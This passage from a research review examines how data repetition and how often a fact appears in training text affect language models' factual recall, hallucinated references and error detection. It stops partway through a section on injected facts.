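Under Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, extra passes can become useless but never harmful. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models and found that too many passes raise the loss, especially for large models with little text. They added a penalty that, in its simplest form, is proportional to R × N/U, where N is the number of parameters. They then used a fuller version of their formula to choose a model size and number of passes for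 500 million distinct tokens and a fixed amount of computation. The resulting 2.2-billion-parameter model, trained for three passes, reached a perplexity of 17.7, compared with 19.3 for the 950-million-parameter model trained for seven passes that was chosen using Muennighoff and colleagues' formula.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated text more directly. A token in the second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as a new one. With up to 20 training tokens per parameter, the average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after four or five passes. With 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten passes. When the text was fixed at a billion distinct tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to about 4 for a 2-billion-parameter model. When the text grew in proportion to the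 model, the best number for web pages stayed near four. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) also found, in theory and in experiments, that a larger collection tolerates more passes.

Chai and Xiong's work helps explain why four passes over everything can do almost no harm while 155 passes over a small pool do a lot. They found that the damage from repeating a whole collection depends on the number of extra passes multiplied by the number of parameters per distinct token. For four passes with 20 training tokens per parameter, that product is about 0.6. For Chudnovsky and colleagues' worst pool, counting only the pool's own tokens, it is nearly 12,000. Chai and Xiong did not test such extreme cases, and they found that repeating only part of the data does less damage than their formula for whole collections implies. But the gap is so large that the "four passes" rule clearly cannot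 be applied to a small pool.

The damage also depends on the training method. Lovelace and colleagues cut their penalty by about 70% with strong weight decay, which continually pulls a model's parameters towards zero. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combined many passes over the same text, stronger regularisation (methods such as weight decay that limit overfitting) and groups of models whose predictions are pooled. It estimates that this combination needs about a fifth as much text as ordinary training to reach the same loss.

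Results differ more when developers repeat one source within a larger mixture. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports that a model can benefit from 15 to 20 repeats of a scarce source when the rest of its training text is plentiful and varied. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, found lower limits of three or four repeats for Wikipedia, four or five for code and five or six for mathematics. Chai and Xiong, who trained on one source at a time, found that code tolerated fewer passes than web pages. It is therefore unclear whether code is more or less sensitive to repetition than prose.

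All these experiments count only exact copies. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) suggests that this may understate repetition for larger models. Two texts with the same meaning produced more similar parameter adjustments in more capable models, so training such a model on a paraphrase may have some of the same effect as repeating the original text.

### Does a higher loss mean more factual errors?

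None of these experiments isolates factual recall. Chudnovsky and colleagues, Chai and Xiong, and Li and colleagues measured only loss, while Hernandez and colleagues also measured copying. Lovelace and colleagues added language tasks, as did Muennighoff and colleagues, but their averages do not show whether a model got more facts wrong. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that the damage they found might not carry over to practical tasks.

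Repetition can damage some skills more than others. In the copying test, the same repetition reduced a model's effective size by at most 15% on ordinary text and by about two thirds on copying. The effect on factual recall could likewise be larger or smaller than the effect on loss, so a model whose loss rises to that of a model half its size may know more or fewer facts than the smaller model.

Loss, like perplexity, is an average over all tokens, so it can also hide lost facts. In Chudnovsky and colleagues' largest model, loss rose by about 0.08 at the most damaging number of repeats. That could mean the probability of every correct token fell by 8%, which would probably leave most answers unchanged. It could also mean a hundredfold drop for one token in 58, and those tokens might be the names and dates.

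Li and colleagues come closest to testing factual knowledge, because they measured loss on Wikipedia articles. When they kept Wikipedia's share of the training text fixed, loss on unseen articles rose sharply beyond two repeats. However, a fixed share with four repeats contains only a quarter as many distinct articles, so the model may have done worse because it never saw many of the facts. When they instead kept the set of articles fixed and repeated it in place of web text, three or four repeats gave the lowest loss.

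Repetition may also have a benefit that held-out loss doesn't directly measure. If the notice about Mira Tollan is in a pool that the model sees 155 times, the model may learn her birthplace better than it would from one exposure. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a fact appears strongly predicts whether a model recalls it. But researchers keep the repeated pages out of the test text, so the loss would not directly reflect what the model learned from the notice. The model could become better at answering questions about Tollan and worse at questions about a poet mentioned once, while its average loss rose by 3%.

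## Do models know frequent facts better because they are frequent?

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) tested more directly how repetition affects recall. They counted the training documents behind each fact, then asked models of up to 176 billion parameters about it. The models answered questions about frequent facts far more accurately than about rare ones. But frequency may not be the reason, because rare facts could also be harder in other ways.

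### Counting the documents behind a fact

A plain text search for the city "Florence" would also find mentions of Florence Nightingale. Entity linking reduces such mistakes by matching each mention in a text to an entry in a database of people, places and things. Kandpal and colleagues ran an entity-linking program over 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. For each entity, they stored a list of the documents that mention it.

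They then applied entity linking to the questions and answers of two tests, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. In "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the question entity is Dante Alighieri and the answer entity is Florence. Suppose Dante appears in documents 3, 348 and 910, and Florence in documents 3, 348 and 2472. Two documents contain both, so the co-occurrence count is 2. If a question names several entities, the method uses the one that appears most often with the answer. They discarded questions with a count of zero because they suspected a linking error.

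Two entities can appear on the same page without the page explaining how they are related. A travel guide might mention a statue of Dante in Florence without saying where he was born. The researchers therefore picked 300 TriviaQA questions and read one of the documents counted for each. Of these documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some relevant information. A count of ten thus corresponds on average to only about three documents that give the answer.

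The method also counts every copy that remains after deduplication, so each reprint of the notice about Mira Tollan would raise the count as much as an independent article would.

Linking does at least combine the different names of one entity, and a model's accuracy can depend on which name a question uses. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models the same questions using different names for the same entity. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Accuracy was higher for names that were frequent in the training data. It was often higher still if the entity was also frequent under its other names, so mentions of "David Guetta" probably help a model somewhat with questions about Jack Back.

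### Accuracy rises with the count

BLOOM-176B, the largest model Kandpal and colleagues tested, correctly answered 25% of TriviaQA questions with about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000. Smaller BLOOM models and the GPT-Neo family, which was trained on different data, showed the same pattern, and both families also showed it on Natural Questions. Most TriviaQA questions concern facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents, so even ordinary trivia appears much more often than Tollan's birthplace.

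In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) repeated the comparison with a stricter count. They used nanochat, a family of small models trained only on a public collection of about 97 million educational web pages. For each question, they retrieved the 100 best-matching pages and kept those that contained the answer. A separate language model checked whether the surrounding text answered the question. Nanochat models with about 2 billion parameters were more than twice as accurate on questions with over 50 confirmed pages as on those with one to five. A 561-million-parameter version showed no such difference, but it got fewer than 1% of the questions right.

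Gu and colleagues also tested questions for which they found no supporting page. On Natural Questions, a 1.9-billion-parameter model answered 0.8% of these correctly, compared with 19.6% of supported questions. Part of this difference comes from the questions themselves rather than the training data. For example, one unsupported question asks who won "last year's" college basketball championship, and its listed answer is correct for only one year.

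Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article instead of a document count. Their test, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions built from Wikidata with one template for each of 16 relations, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. They gave it to ten models from the GPT-Neo, OPT and GPT-3 families.

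The correlation between the logarithm of page views and a correct answer ranged from about 0.1 for a small GPT-Neo model to about 0.4 for davinci-003, a version of GPT-3. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and davinci-003 scored 19%. GPT-3 scored 35% on the whole test.

Popularity mattered more for some relations than for others. Accuracy rose clearly with page views for questions about who directed a film. For questions about which country something is in, accuracy was high at every level of popularity, probably because a model can often guess a country from a name. PopQA's average correlation therefore understates the effect of popularity on facts that a model cannot guess.

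### Are rare facts simply harder?

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether models do worse on questions about rare facts because the questions are badly worded or their answers are disputed. They took questions from Natural Questions that five people had each labelled after seeing a Wikipedia page, and compared each person's answer with the other four. Human accuracy was highest for the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the reverse of the pattern in models. They suggest that questions about rare facts tend to be simpler and the articles about them shorter. The result makes bad wording an unlikely explanation for the models' errors. It doesn't show that rare answers are just as easy to guess, because the annotators had the page in front of them.

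In the same open-book test, GPT-Neo models were far more accurate when given a 300-word passage that contained the answer, especially on rare facts. With the passage, their accuracy was slightly lower for facts with more relevant training documents, much as it was for people. Questions about rare facts were therefore no harder than questions about frequent ones for a model that could read the answer.

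In practice a search program has to find the passage first, which is called retrieval. Kandpal and colleagues added the three best paragraphs from a keyword search of Wikipedia. This raised accuracy at every frequency, and most of all for rare facts. Mallen and colleagues added one paragraph and found the same concentration of gains among unpopular subjects. For popular subjects, retrieval did not help much and sometimes lowered accuracy. Their results for davinci-003 show why:

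| davinci-003 alone | With a retrieved paragraph | Share of PopQA questions | Paragraph contained the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 24% | 83% |
| Right | Wrong | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong | Right | 17% | 88% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 49% | 11% |

By these figures, the model answered about 84% of questions correctly when the retrieved paragraph contained the answer. When the paragraph lacked the answer, the model got only about 10% right, compared with about 22% on the same questions with no paragraph. Most of the errors that remained after retrieval therefore occurred because the search had not found a paragraph containing the answer.

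Gu and colleagues also gave their models a passage that answered the question. This weakened the effect of frequency, but accuracy was still higher for frequent facts. It isn't clear why this differs from Kandpal and colleagues' result. Gu and colleagues' nanochat models are small and may be poor at finding answers in a passage, so knowing something about the topic from training could help them. The rare questions in their set may also be somewhat harder to read. Once the text is available, rare questions are no harder for GPT-Neo or human readers, but this may not be true for every model and test.

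Retrieving a document helps a model even when the model trained on it. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) compared retrieval from a model's training documents with retrieval from new ones. For models with 728 million to 3 billion parameters, the training documents gave 72% to 92% of the benefit of new documents. A wrong answer therefore does not show that the training data lacked the fact.

Models might instead do better on famous entities in general, whether or not the training text contains the particular fact. Kandpal and colleagues tested this by counting documents that mention only the question entity or only the answer entity. Over all questions, accuracy rose with both counts. But among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither count was correlated with accuracy. The researchers conclude that single-entity counts are correlated with accuracy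 overall only because famous entities tend to appear together with more answers. Accuracy on these rare facts was low, though, which would make a weak effect of fame hard to detect.

### Deleting the documents and training again

The evidence so far is correlational. To test for causation, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, the web collection that Lee and colleagues had deduplicated. They sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency band (1 to 10 relevant documents, 10 to 100, and so on), deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on the remaining text. The deletions removed about 30% of C4. Nearly all of that must have come from the highest bands, since the 100 questions in the lowest band account for at most 1,000 documents.

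Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but changed little on questions that had few, which the first model had already answered poorly. This is good evidence that the documents themselves made the frequent facts easier to recall. If the answers had merely been easy to guess, the second model should have guessed them too.

The experiment always deleted every document supporting a fact, so it cannot show how the number of documents matters. It compares 10,000 documents with none, but never with 100. A model might learn a fact mainly from one unusually clear page, and a fact with more documents is more likely to have such a page. Separating this explanation from the effect of repetition requires experiments that insert a fact into the training data a chosen number of times.

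The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. The researchers report only the questions whose documents they deleted, so readers cannot subtract the general decline from the drop in accuracy. A slight decline could hardly explain a large drop in the highest bands, but it could matter in the middle ones. With only 100 questions in each band, an accuracy near 50% also has a margin of error of about 10 points.

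Later retraining experiments suggest that models answer factual questions using more than the documents that state the fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), deleting every document that annotators had marked as supporting any of 50 facts reduced accuracy on those facts by only 9 points. Deleting the results of a keyword search, which included only 76% of the marked documents, reduced it by 15 points. Removing documents chosen by methods that estimate each document's influence from the model's parameter adjustments reduced accuracy even more. Some of these documents taught the model what kind of answer a relation calls for. Kandpal and colleagues deleted so much of C4 that they probably removed many such documents too.

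*Rewriting History* (2025) used a method that requires less compute. The researchers resumed training from early saved versions of OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, after adding relevant documents to the next stretch of training data or removing them. Adding documents generally helped the models learn the facts, and removing them hindered it. But the models still failed to learn some facts after the additions and learned others despite the removals. These results support a causal effect of co-occurrence, though the count alone evidently does not determine whether a model learns a fact.

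### Estimating the effect without retraining

Retraining is expensive, so in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate causal effects from existing models. They used 32 BERT-type models, which fill in a blank in a sentence. They were concerned that such a model might name whatever appears most often with the subject and ignore the rest of the sentence.

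For each subject, the team counted the sentences that it shared with each possible answer. The web browser Safari, for example, shares 269 sentences with Apple and 256 with Google. They gave the models sentences such as "Safari is a product of", followed by a blank, and also sentences about other relations, such as "Safari was sold to". They then measured how much more often a model filled the blank with the most frequent companion (Apple) than with the next most frequent one (Google), while holding the subject and the sentence fixed and adjusting for the rough size of the counts:

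effect = P(model names X, if X is the most frequent companion) − P(model names X, if it is not)

The effect was 18.5 percentage points for BERT-base and averaged 17.8 points across 25 retrained versions of it. It was only 5.8 points for a RoBERTa model that the team trained on the same text. Models with random parameters scored below half a point. A model that always answered correctly would have scored 0.2 points, so knowing the facts cannot explain the result.

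The effect behind these averages varied widely between relations. It was about 58 points for manufacturers and capital cities, but 2 points for birthplaces and almost zero for occupations. BERT therefore seems to have relied heavily on co-occurrence for some kinds of fact and very little for others.

The estimates assume that the researchers included every factor that influences both the counts and the predictions, which they acknowledge nobody can test. BERT models are also much smaller than those Kandpal and colleagues studied, and Elazar and colleagues limited the possible answers to a list for each relation. Still, the result suggests another reason why accuracy rises with the co-occurrence count. A model that always named the city mentioned most often with Dante might get his birthplace right without having learned that he was born there.

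### A forecast from 2023

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to answer rare questions well. For questions in Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, they plotted the accuracy of the BLOOM models against the logarithm of their size, and the points fell close to a straight line (R² = 0.98). If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10^18 parameters, over five million times as many as BLOOM-176B, to match the accuracy of humans or of a strong system trained specifically for question answering.

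The paper's introduction gives a different figure, one quadrillion (10^15), for competitive accuracy on long-tail questions, and doesn't explain the discrepancy. The larger number accompanies the fitted line. Neither is precise, because the fit uses the logarithm of size, so a small change in the slope can change the required size a thousandfold. The researchers found that the answer varied between tests and model families.

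They did not expect more data to solve the problem either. They thought that a collection five times as large would bring only small gains, and that more varied sources would add little because the same facts were rare in all five collections they examined. When TriviaQA questions were ranked by their number of relevant documents, the rankings were very similar across the collections, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

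The forecast assumed that developers would enlarge BLOOM and change nothing else. They have since changed their training data and methods as well, and models have become much better at rare facts without approaching 10^18 parameters. (A 2026 scaling fit estimates the effects of size and frequency together.)

### How newer models handle rare facts

Popularity still predicted accuracy in the models of 2023. Yuan and colleagues tested 31 of them and found a large gap in accuracy between the most and least popular quarters of their questions. The gap was large even for GPT-4, the most accurate model, which answered 65.9% of all questions correctly.

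In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to see where newer models fail. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply the missing detail when given the text that precedes it in the article, typically about 100 words. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions without that text. Two questions asked for the detail, and two reversed the direction, for example by asking which band a musician helped form instead of who formed the band. The models had eight attempts at each question and had to answer correctly in more than half of the attempts that could be graded.

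For Gemini-3-Pro, the researchers compared the fifth of facts from the most visited pages with the fifth from the least visited:

| Gemini-3-Pro | Popular facts | Rare facts |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Known without reasoning first, as share of stored facts | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Known with reasoning first, as share of stored facts | 95.9% | 83.4% |

"Reasoning first" means that the model writes intermediate text before it answers, which Calderon and colleagues call thinking. With thinking, the share of all the popular facts that Gemini-3-Pro recalled rose from about 84% to about 95%, and the share of rare ones rose from about 60% to about 79%. Facts that the model had not stored accounted for only a small part of the remaining gap between popular and rare facts.

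Calderon and colleagues argue that language models get rare facts wrong mainly because they have trouble retrieving what they have stored, and that earlier work wrongly blamed missing knowledge. This explanation fits the newest models in their study better than the small ones. In Gemma3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, rare facts were much less likely than popular ones to be stored at all. The models that Kandpal and Mallen tested may well have failed because they hadn't stored the rare facts either, but nobody has run the test from Calderon and colleagues on them.

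The storage figures may also be somewhat too high. A hundred words of context can help a model infer a detail it never stored, although the team tried to exclude answers that were easy to guess. And these facts are rare only compared with other facts on Wikipedia. A poet like Tollan may have no article, so the results do not show how well Gemini-3-Pro would do on a fact from one local newspaper.

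Another recent test, *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), asked 1,094 questions about obscure facts for which sources give several different accounts. The three strongest models almost always gave at least one documented answer, but they often left out others. Among models whose parameters are public, the best one with over a trillion parameters gave every documented account for 52% of the questions, while those with fewer than 10 billion averaged 5%. Newer models can therefore correctly answer an ordinary quiz question about an obscure fact and still have incomplete knowledge of it.

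A model may also know more about popular entities without making a smaller share of false statements about them. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured the share of reference facts about an entity that a model produced (recall) and the share of its output that was correct (precision). From the least to the most popular entities, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 34% to 47%, but its precision fell from 69% to 62%. DeepSeek V3.2 improved on both measures. The study ranked entities by their number of Wikidata statements, a poor stand-in for mentions in training text, so the exact trend is uncertain. But GPT-5.4's results are a reason not to assume that false statements become rarer at the same rate as recall improves.

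## How does recall depend on frequency and model size together?

Larger models recall more facts, and models of most sizes recall frequent facts more often than rare ones. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) estimated both effects at once in *Predictable Confabulations* by asking 38 models for scholarly references. References suit this purpose because a program can check whether a paper with a given title, authors and year exists.

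### Ten references on each of 24 topics

The topics came in six groups of four, mostly running from broad to narrow. For example, the education group consisted of education (5.9 million works in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly publications), girls' education (72,000), school dropout (19,000) and school dropout prevention in rural areas (32). The researchers had no access to the models' training data, so they used these counts as a stand-in for how often each topic appears in it.

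Each model had to list ten references per topic, and together the models produced 8,913 references. The prompt asked only for the list, which left almost no room to abstain. The results therefore show how good the models' answers were when they had to answer, but not whether they would have abstained if given the option.

A checking service called SourceVerify looked for each reference in OpenAlex, Google Scholar and other databases. It compared the title and identifier (weight 0.25 each), the authors (0.20), and the year and journal (0.15 each). A match added the field's weight, a contradiction subtracted it, and fields that the model had left out did not count. Suppose a reference has the right title, authors and year but the wrong journal, and gives no identifier:

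authenticity = (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 0.6

A language model then rated the reference's relevance to the topic as 1, 0.5 or 0, and the researchers multiplied the two numbers to get a quality score. A reference that cites a real paper without error therefore scores 0.5 if the paper is only partly on topic.

Smith co-founded SourceVerify. The other four authors tested the service against human judgements of 288 references and excluded Smith's ratings. The service never accepted an invented reference. It failed to confirm 17 real references, all of which contained a mistake.

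### The formula

Smith and colleagues fitted a formula to the 16 "dense" models in their sample, which use all their parameters for every token. These had between 1 and 405 billion parameters and supplied 3,661 of the references:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The paper does not give a unit for P, but it must be billions, because using the full count (such as 8,000,000,000) would give a quality above 0.999 for every model on every topic. With P in billions, the formula gives a quality of about 0.69 for a 405-billion-parameter model on a topic of average coverage. The two models of that size averaged 0.64 and 0.70.

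| Model size | Climate change (1,200,000 works) | Rural dropout prevention (32 works) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.47 |

By this formula, a model needs about twice as many parameters to do equally well on a topic with a tenth as many works. The sigmoid is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so coverage makes less difference to a model that does badly on everything, and the gap between the two topics is wider for the larger model.

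Some of the smallest models were near the bottom of the curve. Llama 3.2 1B produced 215 references, and the service could verify only 22 of them. Eight of its nine political science references were to one real book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with a different year each time. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. Gottesman and colleagues found something similar in models that were all trained on the same copy of Wikipedia. Increasing model size from 170 million to 1 billion parameters improved accuracy on facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages, but made little difference to rarer facts.

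Larger models more often name real papers, though they still get some details wrong. The service fully verified 30% of the references from Llama 3.1 8B, 63% from the 70-billion-parameter version and 72% from the 405-billion version. It could not verify 42%, 18% and 13% respectively, and it partly verified the rest.

The middle of a sigmoid is almost straight, so over a limited range accuracy should rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of model size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) fits such a line to the factual accuracy of 93 models with published sizes, then uses it to estimate the parameter counts of commercial models from their accuracy.

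### How much the formula explains

Model size alone accounted for 42% of the variation in quality across the 384 combinations of model and topic, and topic frequency accounted for another 18%. These shares depend on which models and topics the researchers chose. If they had tested only models with 70 to 405 billion parameters, size would probably have explained much less.

The remaining 40% includes large differences between models of the same size. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.32, while Qwen3 8B averaged 0.05. Even within one family, Llama 3.1 70B averaged 0.61 and Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.45. These gaps presumably come from differences in training data and methods.

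### Signal and noise

Smith and colleagues based the formula on superposition, a theory of how neural networks store information. A network represents a concept as a direction in a space with many dimensions. It can store more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, but then retrieving one concept also picks up a little of the others. Two random directions in N dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√N, and the researchers treat this as the noise level.

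With 10,000 dimensions, the typical overlap is 0.01. With 40,000, it is 0.005. A concept stored with a strength of 0.007 would be lost in the noise of the smaller network but could be recalled from the larger one. The researchers assume that the strength of a concept grows as a power of its frequency in the training data, and that the number of usable dimensions grows as a power of the number of parameters. The logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio is then a sum:

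log(signal / noise) = a × log(frequency) + b × log(parameters)

This is why the fitted formula adds the two logarithms. The researchers chose the sigmoid for convenience, because it keeps the result between 0 and 1. They did not look inside any of the models, and they say their data are consistent with this account but do not rule out others.

One alternative is that small models learn rare things and then forget them. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained simple networks on a mixture of frequent and rare tasks. The narrow networks learned a little of a rare task each time it appeared, then lost it while training on the frequent ones. Wider networks retained more between appearances, so their learning accumulated. The team also inserted new tasks at chosen frequencies into the training data of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters.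 Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex.

This experiment is better evidence that size and frequency work together, since the researchers set the frequencies themselves. But it tested tasks, and recalling a birthplace may work differently. Smith and colleagues' scores would look much the same whether the model had stored the fact too weakly to retrieve it, as in the superposition account, or later training had overwritten it, as in this one.

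### What the topic count measures

The weakest part of the formula is S, because it counts different papers and indicates little about how often the training data mentions each one. Any ten of the 8.6 million works on energy would correctly answer the prompt, but there are only 32 works on rural dropout prevention to choose from. Suppose a model could recall one paper in every thousand on any topic. It could name 8,600 energy papers and probably none on rural dropout prevention, even though papers on both topics were equally easy to recall. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that S mixes the number of facts with how often the data reinforces them.

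The study's citation analysis comes closer to measuring the effect of repetition, because a paper's citation count reflects how often other texts mention it. The correctly recalled references had a median of 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B, 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, and 589 for a variant of that version with further training. Across the ten dense models tested, the median fell by slightly more than half for each tenfold increase in size. The simplest explanation is that small models recall only famous papers and larger ones also recall less famous ones. Larger models may also be better at choosing papers that fit a narrow topic, which would lower the median too.

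The study is also limited to English-language references, which have a regular format and may be unusually common in training data. It scores each model on at most ten references per topic. The researchers did not control how often each topic appeared in training, and they say that only experiments that do so could show that frequency causes better recall.

### Would a model need 50 trillion parameters?

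DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size in the study, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token. It scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural dropout prevention. Smith and colleagues use this contrast to show that even very large models are unreliable on rare topics. Rural dropout prevention is the least covered of the 24 topics, but climate change is not the most covered (energy, health and education all have more works). Across all 24 topics, the model's scores had a correlation of only 0.02 with coverage, which the researchers attribute to its scores being close to the maximum on nearly every topic. Its low score on rural dropout prevention may therefore have more to do with that topic than with rare topics in general.

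They also estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural dropout prevention. The published formula gives a lower number. A quality of 0.90 requires z = ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.197, and 0.46 × log₁₀ 32 is 0.692, so:

log₁₀ P = (2.197 + 5.19 − 0.692) / 1.48 = 4.524

That is about 33 trillion. Rounding in the coefficients could put it between 32 and 35 trillion, but the statistical uncertainty is much larger. Changing only the coefficient 1.48 by its standard error of 0.09 gives a range of 18 to 66 trillion. The figure of 50 trillion is within that range, though it does not follow from the numbers in the paper.

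Neither figure is a useful forecast, because both come from extending the curve to models about a hundred times larger than the largest one used to fit it, which had 405 billion parameters. The formula already overestimates DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on this topic, predicting 0.56 when the model scored 0.43. To score 0.90, a model would also have to list ten relevant works out of 32 almost without error, which few researchers in the field could do from memory. For very rare topics, Smith and colleagues recommend giving the model a way to look things up.

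### What should researchers count?

When training data is open, researchers can count how often the names in a fact appear together, which is closer to counting the fact itself. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* did this for OLMo 7B with 1,197 facts in 12 languages, using the names as written in each language. The correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability that the model recalled a fact was 0.93. It was already 0.95 after 30,000 of the 400,000 training steps examined.

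Even so, documents in the language of the question were not the model's only source. OLMo recalled 210 of the facts in Arabic, and 209 of them fell below 3,485 documents, the count that best separated recalled from unrecalled facts in that language. The researchers think that the model learned many of these facts from English text and carried them over. They found that the model's internal representation of a rare fact was more similar to the English version when it recalled the fact than when it got the fact wrong. The successes were concentrated in relations with few possible answers, such as which continent a country is in, so some may have been lucky guesses. If the researchers' explanation is right, a count of Arabic documents alone understates how much the model has read about a fact.

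Counting names also differs from counting entities. Gottesman and colleagues looked for passages about each entity using name matching, Wikipedia's links, an entity-linking program and a program that works out what words like "he" or "the team" refer to. At least 97% of the passages they found were about the right entity. With a search for the exact full name, that share fell to 84% at the greatest depth they tried. For most of the 1,000 entities in their test, their method also found more correct passages than any of the text searches.

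A model may learn more from passages that name entities explicitly. Among facts with more than 1,000 shared passages, those that Gottesman and colleagues' largest model answered correctly tended to come from passages that explicitly named both the subject and the answer. A model might therefore learn less from an obituary that says "she was born in Askevik" three paragraphs after Mira Tollan's name than from the sentence "Mira Tollan was born in Askevik". This is only a correlation, and it did not appear among the rarest facts.

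Nishida and colleagues ran a pilot test on 14,489 pairs of questions that differed only in the name used for the subject. Pythia-12B answered 7,106 correctly when the question used the title of the subject's Wikipedia article, but it got 2,821 of those (40%) wrong when the question used another name. In 608 other pairs, the model was right only with the other name. In the full test, changes of spelling or punctuation caused few errors, but initials such as "NYT" for *The New York Times* caused many.

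When a question used the article title, the entity's total count under all its names still predicted accuracy after adjusting for the title's count (a correlation of 0.15 for Pythia-12B). The title's count barely improved the prediction after adjusting for the total. The total is therefore usually the better single measure, but it will overestimate how well a model answers questions that use an unfamiliar name.

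### Why a strong trend makes a weak detector

Frequency predicts average recall well, but it is much less useful for flagging individual answers that are probably wrong. The 0.93 correlation for OLMo is with the share of facts recalled at each frequency, which averages over many facts. Nishida and colleagues compared counts with the model's score on individual questions and found correlations of only 0.10 to 0.24. They used different models and questions, but much of the gap comes from averaging.

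An invented example shows how. Suppose a model faces 5,000 questions in five equal groups:

| Documents that give the fact | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30% |
| 100 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 60% |
| 100,000 | 70% |

The correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of the count is 1 across the five groups, but only 0.28 across the 5,000 individual questions. A detector that flagged every answer in the two rarest groups would catch 52% of the wrong answers, but 35% of the flagged answers would be right. Every group contains many right and many wrong answers, which cannot be separated by count within the group.

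For OLMo, too, the best frequency cut-off predicted recall only slightly better than always guessing the more common outcome. In Arabic, the cut-off was right in 988 of 1,197 cases, while always predicting failure was right in 987. In English, where the model usually succeeded, the cut-off was right 82.2% of the time and always predicting success was right 81.7% of the time, excluding facts written identically in another language. The largest improvement was in Spanish, from 53.3% to 58.5%.

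Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, tested counts directly as an error detector. They used two RedPajama models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and built a suffix array over the models' 1.3 trillion tokens of training text. With it they counted how often short runs of tokens from each question and answer occurred there. They measured success with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. (The invented example above gives 0.66.)

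On questions the models had to answer from memory, the counts for the question reached about 0.6. The model's confidence, measured by the average log-probability of the tokens in its answer, did better on every test. The average count differed between right and wrong answers on TriviaQA by more than chance would explain (p = 0.00003), but the two distributions overlapped so much that the count was little help in predicting whether any one answer was right.

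The counts were somewhat more useful in combination with confidence. Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Adding counts raised the best accuracy from 77.6% to 78.2% on TriviaQA and from 64% to 75% on Natural Questions, though the Natural Questions results varied widely between runs. In some of the Natural Questions errors that the counts helped to catch, the model had repeated the label that marked each question in its prompt rather than stating something false.

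These counts measure how often the wording appears in the training text, which is only loosely related to whether the text contains the fact. About 21% of the four-token sequences in the Natural Questions test never occur in the training text, but a model can still answer a question whose exact wording it wasn't trained on. Very common answers were also often wrong, perhaps because models default to stock phrases.

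The co-occurrence count tracked accuracy best in Gottesman and colleagues' study, so it might make a better detector. However, calculating it requires the correct answer, which a detector does not have. A detector could instead count how often the subject appears with the model's answer, but a wrong answer can have a high count too. In Elazar and colleagues' Safari example, Apple and Google had almost equal counts, so a count would hardly distinguish the right manufacturer from the wrong one.

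## How many times must a fact appear, and do identical copies count?

Several teams have measured how many exposures a model needs to learn a fact by inventing facts and adding them to the training data a chosen number of times. The number ranged from about 15 to more than 900, depending on the model, the rest of the training text and the test. Some teams also compared identical copies with paraphrases.

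### Ten copies or ten paraphrases

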